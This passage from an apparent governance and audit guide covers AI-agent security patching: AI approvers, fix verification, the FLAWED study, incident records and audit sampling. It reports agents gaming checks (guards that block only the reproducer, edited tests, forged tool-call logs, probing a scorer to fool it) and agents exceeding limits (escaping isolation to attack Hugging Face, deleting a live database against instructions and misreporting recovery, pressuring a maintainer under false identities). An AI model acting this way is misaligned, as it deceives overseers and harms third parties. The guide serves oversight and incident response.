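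A software company could use a smaller version, in which someone outside the team asks the second maintainer soon after a merge why the first check in 8d1f was wrong. An honest reviewer may have forgotten the reason by the time of a yearly audit, so written reasons are the more practical evidence then. For serious flaws, Segal and colleagues suggest requiring a person to write down what the flaw allowed, which security property the patch restores and which tests cover it. An AI could draft this text too, but a short conversation would often reveal whether the reviewer understands it.

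### AI reviewers as approvers

The company that He and colleagues studied eventually let some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval. The main argument for this is capacity. An AI reviewer can examine every change within minutes, apply the same checks at any hour and leave a full log of what it read. A tired person who approves forty changes without comment may contribute less. A second person's time is probably better spent on other work than on reviewing a spelling correction in the documentation.

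Kainan and Hershman allow for this in their format. Their review agent classifies a change and approves or rejects it, with no person involved if the change is negligible. In their example, the agent gives a "STANDARD" change the verdict "APPROVED", but a person must still authorise the merge. This condition appears in the summary, so an auditor who read only the verdict would miss it. The statement also names the team that runs the review agent as its owner, so somebody is accountable for how it works.

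Bodkin and colleagues oppose replacing human understanding with AI review unless someone can prove the review is adequate. They are concerned with AI research at the leading developers, where mistakes could affect the next generation of models, but parts of their argument also apply to ordinary software. If the same model writes and reviews a patch, it may overlook the same mistake twice. Hostile text in the code can influence the reviewing agent as well as the writing agent. Anyone who can both submit a change and edit the review agent's prompt can in effect approve their own work.

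I think the objections are decisive for security patches like F-204. Such a patch is often short, a mistake in it can expose every user, and its reviewer has to imagine requests that the tests don't cover. An AI review is a useful extra check, but a person should approve the patch. For low-risk changes, a company could reasonably accept an AI approver if it defines those changes in advance, uses a separate configuration for the reviewer and keeps patch authors from accessing that configuration. The record should then name the AI reviewer as the approver, because a record that names a person is false if that person's account automatically repeats the agent's verdict.

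Auditors' views are much less clear. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance software company Vanta, RK asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers for certain changes, and what evidence the auditor had wanted. RK also asked how to stop Vanta's automatic test from flagging such merges as exceptions. The post shows that companies are considering the practice, but not that an auditor has allowed it. There seems to be no published case of an auditor accepting or rejecting AI-only approval.

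CC8.1, the SOC 2 criterion on changes, is open to interpretation on who or what may approve a change. A company that wants to use an AI approver should show its auditor the proposed rule and a sample record when they agree on the evidence, and get the auditor's answer in writing. If the company has promised customers that a person reviews every change, it will also have to change that promise before using the AI approver.

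## Verifying the fix and closing the finding

In the invented example, the second maintainer read pull request 881 and saw the test results for commit a2c9 before approving the pull request. Even so, finding F-204 should stay open after the merge. The patch may block the reported request but let a similar one through, the merge may have altered the code, and every user is still running release 4.2.0.

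### Testing the merged code

The tester first takes the reproducer that confirmed the flaw at intake and runs it on 4b7e, the commit behind release 4.2.0, and on the merged commit, e90d. On 4b7e, it should still fetch the file planted outside the download folder. If it doesn't, perhaps because the test account has expired, its failure on e90d doesn't show that the fix works. On e90d, the server should return an ordinary error, keep running and send no part of the file. A crash could also stop the file from being sent, but then any user could shut down the server.

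Next, the tester tries related attack paths. For a path traversal, these include "../" in encoded form, a full path from the top of the disk, a link inside the download folder that points outside it, and the neighbouring folder "downloads-old" that the first version of the patch left exposed. The tester also checks other parts of the program that open files by name. The tester should list all of these before reading the patch, because they may otherwise assume that the paths it covers are the only ones.

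The third test checks whether normal behaviour is unchanged. The regular tests cover part of this, but the tester should add valid requests that resemble the attack, such as one for a file called "report..final.pdf".

Whoever wrote the patch should not run any of these tests. In the invented case, that rules out the first maintainer, who directed run R-3118 and wrote a2c9, and a new run under C-57. An agent with a different model and configuration can run the tests if it can't edit them and a person reads the results. When OpenAI audited the tests in a coding benchmark, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own judgment before using the agents' analysis. The engineers were more likely than the agents to mark a task as broken.

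For every test, the company keeps the test code, the commit, the environment, the command, the time, the tester's account and the full output, with digests of the code and output. The environment matters because Windows, for example, treats a backslash as a folder separator and Linux doesn't. In the invented case, a tester from another team runs every test on 16 January at 15:30 UTC, in a container (a packaged copy of the operating system and web server) with digest 88fa.

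| Test | Test code | Result on 4b7e | Result on e90d | Output digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducer | One request, 9ac2 | Fetched the planted file | Ordinary error; server kept running | 71bd |
| Related attack paths | 14 requests, c3f8 | Six fetched a file from outside the folder | None did | 0e5a |
| Normal behaviour | 212 regular tests and 11 unusual file names, d19e | All passed | All passed | b240 |

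Eight of the 14 related requests also failed on the old version, so they are weak evidence that the patch works. The six that worked on the old version and now fail are much stronger evidence.

### The FLAWED study

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet measured how often a model's patch really fixes a flaw. They wrote the paper for 1Password, the password manager company, which published it in August 2026 and updated it in October.

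They chose six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths. All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that solutions to older flaws often end up in a model's training data and inflate its success rate.

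ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches in three ways: in a single attempt, in repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, and by exploring the code freely. Each flaw had nine prompts, which differed in style, detail and correctness. Each model wrote twenty patches for every combination of method and prompt, 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared, from the run's transcript, to have looked up the official fix.

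A patch succeeded if it closed all known exploit paths and made no erroneous changes to the application's behaviour. The researchers expected a success rate above 67%, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
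| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports a 47% success rate. That is close to the sum of the first two rows, so it seems to include patches that didn't meet the study's definition of success.

The most common failure was an incomplete fix. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that 49.3% of patches left at least one exploit path open. The models often closed the demonstrated path but missed a parallel one elsewhere in the program.

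More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the way to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, user input could reach a component that executes expressions. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, but an attacker might still find an input that avoids those characters. The right fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* reports that 17% of all patches were robust fixes.

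Other patches broke things that had worked. Some rejected valid input as well as malicious input, and some replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.

According to Underhill, 50.4% of patches fixed the flaw when the prompt contained no guidance, compared with 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The models often followed wrong instructions even when the results of their own commands contradicted those instructions. 1Password gives 31% for correct guidance and 15% for wrong guidance, but describes these as the shares of patches that fixed the flaw and left other behaviour intact. The two figures for wrong guidance can agree only if hardly any of those fixes had side effects, so 1Password may have mixed two measures. An auditor who finds a bad patch should check the run log to see whether the prompt gave the wrong cause for the flaw.

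### How much weight the figures can bear

The grading is the study's weakest point. Each model graded its own patches and the other model's, and the researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) notes that, by the paper's own account, these grades matched the researchers' manual review only 65.9% of the time. The reference answer for the Linux flaw was the official fix, which contained a bug that the kernel's maintainers corrected one commit later. Of the 783 patches for that flaw, 248 had the same bug, and the graders caught it in 24.

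Flyingpenguin accuses 1Password of disinformation. The accusation goes too far, since the paper disclosed these problems and the missed kernel bugs made the models look better than they were. But an error rate of one in three can distort the results in either direction. The study also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether programmers would have done better than 26%. The kernel's maintainers got their own first fix wrong, which is a good reason to test human patches just as strictly.

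In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) finds arithmetic errors in the FLAWED paper and objects to its claim that there was very little prior work. For instance, Meta (2025) had published a benchmark for AI-written security fixes, which FLAWED doesn't cite. Hussain used to work for Trail of Bits, a security firm that has also criticised FLAWED and whose engineers wrote patches that it examines. 1Password now concedes that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back.

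Six flaws are enough to show that capable models can repeatedly produce patches that look right and aren't, but too few to estimate a failure rate for security patches in general. The 6,080 patches are repeated attempts at the same six problems, and success varied considerably between problems, so replacing one flaw could noticeably change the average. The researchers also picked flaws with complicated fixes, whereas the invented F-204 is in a single handler, so the 26% is not an estimate of the chance that its patch works.

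Results for simpler flaws are better. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a test on 20 flaws in Python projects. Most had compact fixes, and some were path traversals. GPT-5.5 fixed 50% overall and 60% when it had the full security advisory, even though it had at most 20 turns and no command line. In the FLAWED study, the most detailed prompts raised the share of patches that fixed the flaw from 51.8% to 76.3%, according to Underhill. CyberScoop notes that the study left out newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, so its rates may already be out of date. Even with a success rate of 60% or 76%, a company still has to find the patches that failed.

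### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

The usual check on a generated patch is to run the reproducer and the existing tests. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how much this check misses. They used three repair systems, each with two models from 2025, to patch 209 known flaws in C and C++ programs. Of the resulting patches, 2,952 stopped the original attack and passed the existing tests. Yu and colleagues then ran the tests that the projects' developers had added for their own fixes, and 1,250 of these patches (42.3%) failed.

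In one case, a PHP function that generates a range of values crashed when a program gave it a decimal number and a string. The developers' fix made the function treat both as numbers, as the PHP specification requires, but the generated patch made it reject them with an error. The patch stopped the crash, so it passed the earlier tests, but it would have broken programs that relied on the specification.

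A failure in the stricter tests therefore doesn't always mean that the flaw is still open. Yu and colleagues found that 680 of the 1,250 patches violated a specification, 515 changed the wrong part of the program and 55 were poor code. The stricter tests also missed some bad patches. Of the 1,702 that passed, 172 bypassed a check instead of correcting the cause. Some deleted an assertion, a line that stops the program when a condition is false, and others set a variable just before the assertion so that the condition was always true.

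For F-204, the agent could easily write a guard like this by refusing any name that begins with "../", the exact text in the reproducer. The reproducer would fail and all 212 regular tests would pass, but "reports/../../secret" would still work. The results for the related attack paths would expose the guard, because at least one request would succeed on e90d. If the record lacks these results, an auditor can't rule out a guard, however many tests passed.

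An agent can also change the test. If R-3118 had edited the reproducer to check only that the server answers without crashing, the reproducer would report success on almost any patch. The edited script's digest would no longer match the 9ac2 in the intake record, and the run log should contain the edit. To keep such an edit from affecting the result, the tester takes the reproducer from the intake record and never from the agent's branch. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, the security test similarly enters the project only after the agent has stopped.

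Changes to the regular tests are harder to judge because a fix that deliberately changes what the program does can legitimately require changes to tests of the old behaviour. The tester should run the tests from before the patch, at commit 5f31, on the merged code and list every one that fails. The reviewer then records why the patch changed or deleted each affected test. The tester should also run any new test for the flaw on commit 4b7e. If it passes there, it can't detect the flaw. There seems to be no published count of how often agents rewrite tests during security repairs, so a company can't assume that it is rare.

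Tests can be too strict as well. In the Python study, five of the security tests rejected valid fixes, and correcting the tests raised the models' success rates by three to seven percentage points. A company can recheck a disputed repair in this way only if it has kept the patch and the exact version of the test.

### From the merge to a running release

The release build can still omit the fix. Many projects build releases from a separate branch, and the fix will be missing if nobody copies it there. The build may also pick up an old copy of a library. The company should use the build record described earlier to confirm that the release was built from a commit containing e90d's changes, and run the reproducer again on the finished package.

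The invented company runs the application on 12 servers of its own, and some customers install it themselves.

| Time (UTC) | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January, 10:22 | Merge | Commit e90d |
| 16 January, 15:30 | Test of the merged code | Three sets of results, with digests |
| 10 February, 09:00 | Build | Build record for commit b716, with e90d in its history; package digest 2f6c |
| 10 February, 11:15 | Test of the package | Reproducer 9ac2 failed safely on 2f6c |
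| 10 February, 13:00 | Release 4.2.1 | Published package, digest 2f6c; notice to customers |
| 12 February, 08:40 | Deployment | All 12 servers report that they are running 2f6c |
| 12 February, 10:00 | Closure | Security lead marks F-204 as fixed |

The deployment entry must come from the running program, because a server may have the new files on its disk but keep running the old program until somebody restarts it. For customers who install the application themselves, the company can usually prove only that it published the release and told them. The closure should state this limit so that nobody later assumes every installation is fixed.

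F-204 took 30 days from intake to deployment on the company's own servers. The delay can be much longer across an industry. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* reports an estimate by the security vendor Tuskira that three to five months pass between the private disclosure of an open-source flaw and a deployed fix at a company that uses the software. The estimate is for flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found.

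If the code is public, attackers can read a merged patch and work out the flaw before the fix is released. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help, according to Anthropic. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) warns that organisations may have only hours to install a fix after a flaw becomes public. In the invented case, attackers could have studied e90d for 25 days before any customer could install 4.2.1. A project with public code could keep the patch private until the release is ready, as long as it preserves the review records.

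### Closing states

Anthropic has defined a patched flaw in different ways, which shows why a company should define each state in advance. The states below apply to findings the company has accepted, while reports that fail at intake have their own closing reasons. "Reopened" cancels a closure, but it should be recorded in the same history as the other states.

| State | Condition | Who may set it |
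|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Independent tests passed on the release, and it runs on all systems that the closure covers | The security lead, but never someone who wrote the patch or directed the agent |
| Risk accepted | The flaw is real, and a named person has decided to leave it until a set date | The person accountable for the affected system |
| Withdrawn | New evidence shows that the finding was false, a duplicate or out of scope | The security lead, with a second person's agreement |
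| Reopened | New evidence contradicts the reason for closure | Anyone, including an agent |

An agent may gather the evidence for closing a finding and propose its new state, but a person should set that state. Reopening a finding can be easier, because a mistaken reopening wastes a few hours of someone's time, while a mistaken closure can leave a flaw in running software for years with nobody looking for it.

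A decision to accept the risk needs reasons that somebody can check later. Tuskira suggests asking whether the vulnerable code runs in production, who can reach it, whether there are signs of an attack, and whether another control already blocks the exploit. All four answers can change, so the finding should reopen automatically on the set date unless the accountable person renews the decision. A finding that is only waiting for the next release is still open, and the company shouldn't mark it as an accepted risk to meet a deadline.

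The history must keep every earlier state, with its date, evidence and the person who set it. If somebody gets around the new check in the download handler, the company reopens F-204 and repeats all the tests, adding the new request to the related attack paths. In June, a developer read the log of R-3118 while investigating a failed download. If the new check blocked a valid file name, the company should file that side effect as a separate defect linked to F-204 rather than reopen F-204, because the original flaw is still fixed.

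## Incident records

In the invented example, the hosting platform recorded a push at 14:09:12 on 15 January that is missing from the log of run R-3118. The auditor noticed the omission thirteen months later. The company now has to find out what happened, tell anyone affected and keep it from happening again. An incident record holds the evidence for all three tasks in one place.

### What opens a record

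A company should decide in advance which events require an incident record, because a team that depends on its agents may be tempted to treat an awkward event as normal. At least five kinds of event should require one. The examples are invented.

| Event | Example | Where the company would notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Action outside scope | An agent with the task of fixing F-204 edits the release script | Run log, compared with the prompt |
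| Blocked attempt | The agent tries to merge its own pull request, and the platform refuses | The platform's log of refused requests |
| Harmful change | A command deletes customers' files | Log of the changed system, or a complaint |
| False report | The closing message claims that all tests passed, but three failed | Tool results, compared with the message |
| Missing log | The platform lists a push that no run log contains | The platform's log, compared with the run logs |

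An agent's permissions can allow an action that is outside the scope of its task. Configuration C-57 allows writes anywhere in the project folder, so no control would stop the edit to the release script. Somebody has to compare the edit with the task to tell whether it was in scope.

Blocked attempts need a threshold for opening an incident record. Agents make many calls that fail for harmless reasons, such as a wrong path, and a record for each would make the serious ones hard to find. The company could just count routine refusals, and open a record if the agent keeps trying after a refusal or if the target is a password, a log, an approval or somebody else's system. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it was developing a similar list, which includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

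False reports can make an incident worse. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. It told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could still recover.

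The Replit agent also wrote that it had panicked. The record should quote this as the agent's message, not list it as the cause of the incident. Auditors should check the database's log for the command that ran, and they can establish what is recoverable only by testing the backup.

### The fields of the record

The invented company opens incident I-12 for the unexplained push. All February dates are in the year after the run.

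| Field | Invented entry for I-12 |
|---|---|
| Event | 15 January, 14:09:12 UTC; push from repair-agent without an entry in the run log |
| Detection | 16 February, 16:20; the auditor, who compared the platform's log with the run log |
| Affected runs and systems | R-3118 and 46 other runs that used the same test script; the hosting platform |
| Configuration in force | C-57 for R-3118; test script, digest 6d13 |
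| Containment | 16 February, 16:35; security lead stopped all runs and revoked repair-agent's key |
| Preserved evidence | Log of R-3118 (e6b4), list of pushes (19fa) and test script (6d13), exported on 16 February, 17:10 |
| People notified | Security lead, 16:25; head of engineering, 17:00; no customers, because the push contained only test results |
| Cause | The script uploads its report under the agent's account; confirmed on 17 February from the script and the platform's entry |
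| Corrective change | The script gets its own account; approved on 18 February |
| Change record | C-83 replaced by C-84 |

The list of affected runs usually starts with one run and grows. Here the company found the other 46 by searching all run logs for the script's digest. In the July case, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

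An incident record should list the cause as "unknown" until someone can name the evidence for it. Corrections should be new, dated entries, as in the history of a finding. OpenAI (2026) did this publicly when it added dated updates to its first notice about the attack.

### When each company knew

The July attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet, but they reached it and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The table combines times from OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's first notice and the independent investigation.

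| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed release of internal data from a Hugging Face production server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, without knowing which model was behind the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
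| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice |

A single "date of discovery" would not show when each company learned what. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but neither made the connection until three days later, when OpenAI sent a routine notification asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found among files from its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. A company should therefore tell other affected parties early and give them exact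 identifiers, even if it doesn't know the cause yet.

The delay was much longer in an Australian case. An agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The access was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. "August" is too vague for an incident record. Notification took 40 days if the discovery was on 1 August, but only ten if it was on 31 August. A 40-day gap would suggest a slow decision to notify, while a ten-day gap would suggest mainly slow detection, and the two failures have different remedies. The exact time also matters because some legal deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

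An incident can affect people outside any company's systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. The record of such an incident should list every name and account the agent used and every message it sent. A maintainer who seems to have heard from several people can't easily find out that they were all one agent, so the company that ran the agent has to tell the maintainer.

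### First steps on discovery

Whoever discovers an incident should take five steps, before trying to explain it:

1. Stop the run and revoke its credentials, but keep its machine and disk.
2. Suspend the automatic deletion of every log that could be relevant.
3. Export the logs, the manifest and the affected system's records, and compute a digest of each file.
4. Ask the model's provider, and any other company whose systems the agent used, to preserve their logs.
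5. Start a timeline in UTC, with the source of each entry and the time somebody added it.

Stopping the agent comes first because it can do a lot of damage while people discuss what an alert means. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between OpenAI's alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, and the agents gained further access in the meantime. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a better default than waiting for proof of harm, because a company can usually restart a paused run.

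Both companies sensibly rebuilt machines that the agents had compromised, but rebuilding a machine erases the traces of the attack, so responders need to copy the disk first. OpenAI preserved the storage of at least one system, an internal server that it took offline when it discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. It also arranged to both preserve and remove the files that the agents had placed in an outside storage account. Those files contained the credentials that led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

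The request to the provider is urgent because the provider may not keep its copies for long. An outside victim depends even more on other people's records. For example, Hugging Face could study the commands in detail, but only OpenAI could identify the models and runs behind them.

### How investigators reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its technical timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length. Most of the material came from a machine outside OpenAI and Hugging Face that the agents had used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this machine, matched them with its own platform logs and decrypted most of the hidden content.

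The 17,600 figure counts only recovered actions, so the real total may be higher. Not all of these actions were attacks on Hugging Face's systems. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of them, more than a quarter, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed release of data from a production server. Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events, but "full" can only have meant everything the company had recovered.

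Hugging Face had language models read the log because it contained so many events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. It switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A company that expects to investigate its agents this way should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

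OpenAI's records show how many agents were involved. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two researchers from METR, both independent research organisations, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up and about 1,300 transcripts of runs. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face's timeline, written without these records, refers to a single "agent".

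The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The three researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls, which OpenAI retrieved for them. A harness that records the time of each event would have made these estimates unnecessary.

To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' machines had been reset during the runs.

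The three also had to rely on AI to read the material, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One of their analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An incident record should therefore mark which conclusions a person has checked against the logs.

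### What the investigators couldn't settle

At least 96 of the transcripts (roughly 7%) contain misleading tool-call entries, in which the logged command is not the one that ran. All the cases Greenblatt and the METR researchers found were small, obvious tests. But their automatic search missed some known cases, and more careful deception would be harder to find, so 7% is best read as a minimum.

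OpenAI's account is more reassuring, reporting that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent edited a stored log, since a harness can accurately record a false result. But OpenAI doesn't explain this, and anyone who read only its report would probably trust the tool-call entries too much. The incident record should include both statements and identify the affected transcripts.

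The message board raises a similar problem. Agents had administrator rights on the system that stored it by 19 July, so they may have been able to delete messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Greenblatt and the METR researchers saw no successful deletion and consider one unlikely, but they can't rule it out. A copy made before agents had those rights would have been better evidence.

The outside researchers' copy had no messages from before 6 July, because OpenAI had replaced the server and the new one started empty. OpenAI's own timeline lists messages from May and June, so some record of them must have survived, perhaps in the storage it preserved on 5 July. The researchers saw only one transcript from that period and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps. They also couldn't explain why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators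 of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt, the period began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigation excluded the message boards of May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. An incident record should state who chose the scope of an investigation and what it left out. Otherwise, a reader may assume that nothing happened during a period the record doesn't mention.

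### From cause to corrective change

The three accounts of the attack differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. Greenblatt and the METR researchers conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This explanation has the best support because these researchers could read the agents' reasoning and messages as well as see their actions. However, reasoning text can be incomplete.

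The cause includes the agents' tasks as well as their motive. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. It concludes that tasks without a reachable solution were a significant factor in agents looking for other ways to succeed. A company that repairs software could face a milder version of this if it asks an agent to fix a flaw that doesn't exist or pass a broken test.

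The configuration mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI replaced the test's simple harness and system prompt with those of Codex, its coding product. The rate at which agents compromised systems outside their task could then fall by more than 99%. A record that named only the models might lead a reader to expect the same behaviour from every product that uses them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR would ask about such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the root cause. A company that only uses a model can't answer the question about training. But it can find out which permissions, prompts and tools contributed, and should list the model's training as a possible cause that only the provider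 can investigate.

The corrective change then goes through the same proposal, test and approval as any other change to an agent. The record of I-12 must refer to C-84, and the change record for C-84 must give I-12 as its reason. Without that reason, a developer who wants to simplify the setup a year later may give the test script the agent's account again. After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, the company announced that it would separate development databases from live ones. An auditor would want the change record for that separation and a test showing that the agent can no longer reach live data from development.

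### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because a control worked or by luck. For example, malicious code in an Amazon extension failed to run because of a syntax error. Companies are more likely to lose track of near misses than of incidents, because nobody outside the company complains about a near miss.

OpenAI had several warnings before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were again using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 11 July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

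Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on warning signs. That is fair for 27 June, but less so for 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident and took the server offline. However, OpenAI did not connect the events. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

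Near misses should go into the same list as incidents, with the same numbering and a label that distinguishes them. A near-miss entry can be shorter, but it needs the time, the run, the configuration, what prevented the harm, and who decided to continue and why. Before an entry is closed, somebody should search the list for earlier entries that involve the same system or behaviour. At OpenAI, such a search on 5 July could have turned up the two earlier observations of a message board. Finding them might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given the leaders a reason to ask about the agents' communication before evaluations resumed.

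If new evidence shows that a near miss did cause harm, the company changes the label but keeps the number and the original assessment. An entry can be useful even when nothing further happens. Suppose repair-agent had tried to merge pull request 881 itself, and the platform had refused because C-57 doesn't allow merges. If a developer later proposes a configuration that lets the agent merge small changes, the security lead can find that entry and ask for a test of how the agent uses the new permission before approving the configuration.

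## How an auditor tests the evidence

In the invented case, the auditor found the unexplained push by comparing one run log with the hosting platform's records. An audit of a whole period applies the same method to every security fix that agents made, then examines some of the fixes closely. The auditor works in this order:

1. Get the complete list of findings from the ticket system and the complete list of merged changes from the hosting platform.
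2. Match the two lists item by item.
3. Select items to test.
4. Follow each selected finding forward to the release, and each selected merge back to its finding.
5. Recompute the digests.
6. Compare the configuration of each run with the one in force at the time.
7. Run the reproducer on the old and new versions.
8. Question the reviewer.
9. Establish the cause and extent of each exception.
10. Report the results.

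### Design and operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because people don't follow it, and the auditor has to test for both. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for audits of financial controls, the test of design checks whether the control would prevent or detect failures if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. The test of operation checks whether such people actually operated it that way.

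Suppose the invented company's rule only stops accounts from approving their own pull requests. An auditor who samples a hundred approvals may find that all of them comply. The rule worked as written in the sample, but its design still lets maintainers approve patches from agent runs they started.

An auditor usually tests design by following one item through the whole process, using the same documents and software as the staff. The PCAOB calls this a walkthrough. To test the automatic gate that checks changes before a merge, the auditor can also submit a harmless change, without a signed statement, to a copy of the repository. If the gate lets the change through, the auditor doesn't need to sample real merges.

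An auditor has to test whether controls operated throughout the period. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one if the company controls changes to its systems. The auditor may therefore need only a few test changes and the full history of the gate's rules to test the gate, but has to sample approvals by people. If the company replaced the gate's rules in February, an auditor reporting on the whole quarter has to test both versions.

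### Two lists for one quarter

In the first quarter of the invented year, the ticket system contains 1,200 findings, numbered F-1 to F-1200.

| Outcome | Findings |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | 300 |
| Rejected | 540 |
| Accepted and fixed | 240 |
| Accepted and still open | 90 |
| Accepted as a risk | 30 |

The auditor should run the query for the list of findings or watch someone run it, because a filter could leave some out. Gaps in the numbering would reveal deleted reports, but not reports that never got a number. To look for those, the auditor takes some candidate flaws from the scanning agents' run logs and searches for them in the ticket system.

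The second list comes from the hosting platform and contains 248 security merges made by agents. The auditor starts from all merges and picks out those that repair-agent pushed, those whose commit message names a run, and those whose commits appear in a run log. This still misses merges by agents that worked under a developer's account without a log, so the auditor can check a few of the remaining merges against the model provider's usage records.

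The auditor matches the 240 fixed findings to the 248 merges item by item, because the totals alone don't show how many merges lack a finding. If ten merges had no finding and two fixed findings had no merge, the difference would also be eight. In the invented case, each fixed finding has exactly one merge, and the other eight merges have no finding listed. A patch that was merged but not yet released would belong to an open finding, so the auditor also checks those eight against the other 960 findings and finds no match.

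For these eight merges, the company has no record of a reported flaw, a severity rating, a reproducer or a decision to make the change. Nobody can test whether the fix worked without first working out what it was meant to fix. The auditor reads the pull requests and run logs, with these invented results:

| Merges | Explanation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | While repairing one flaw, an agent noticed another and patched it separately | Real flaws bypassed intake, and nobody checked which releases they affect |
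| 2 | The patch repeats an earlier fix on an older release branch, but its message lacks the finding's number | The finding exists, and only the link is missing |
| 2 | Somebody labelled an ordinary change as a security fix | No finding was necessary |
| 1 | There is no run log, and nobody can explain the change | Possibly unauthorised, so the company opens an incident record |

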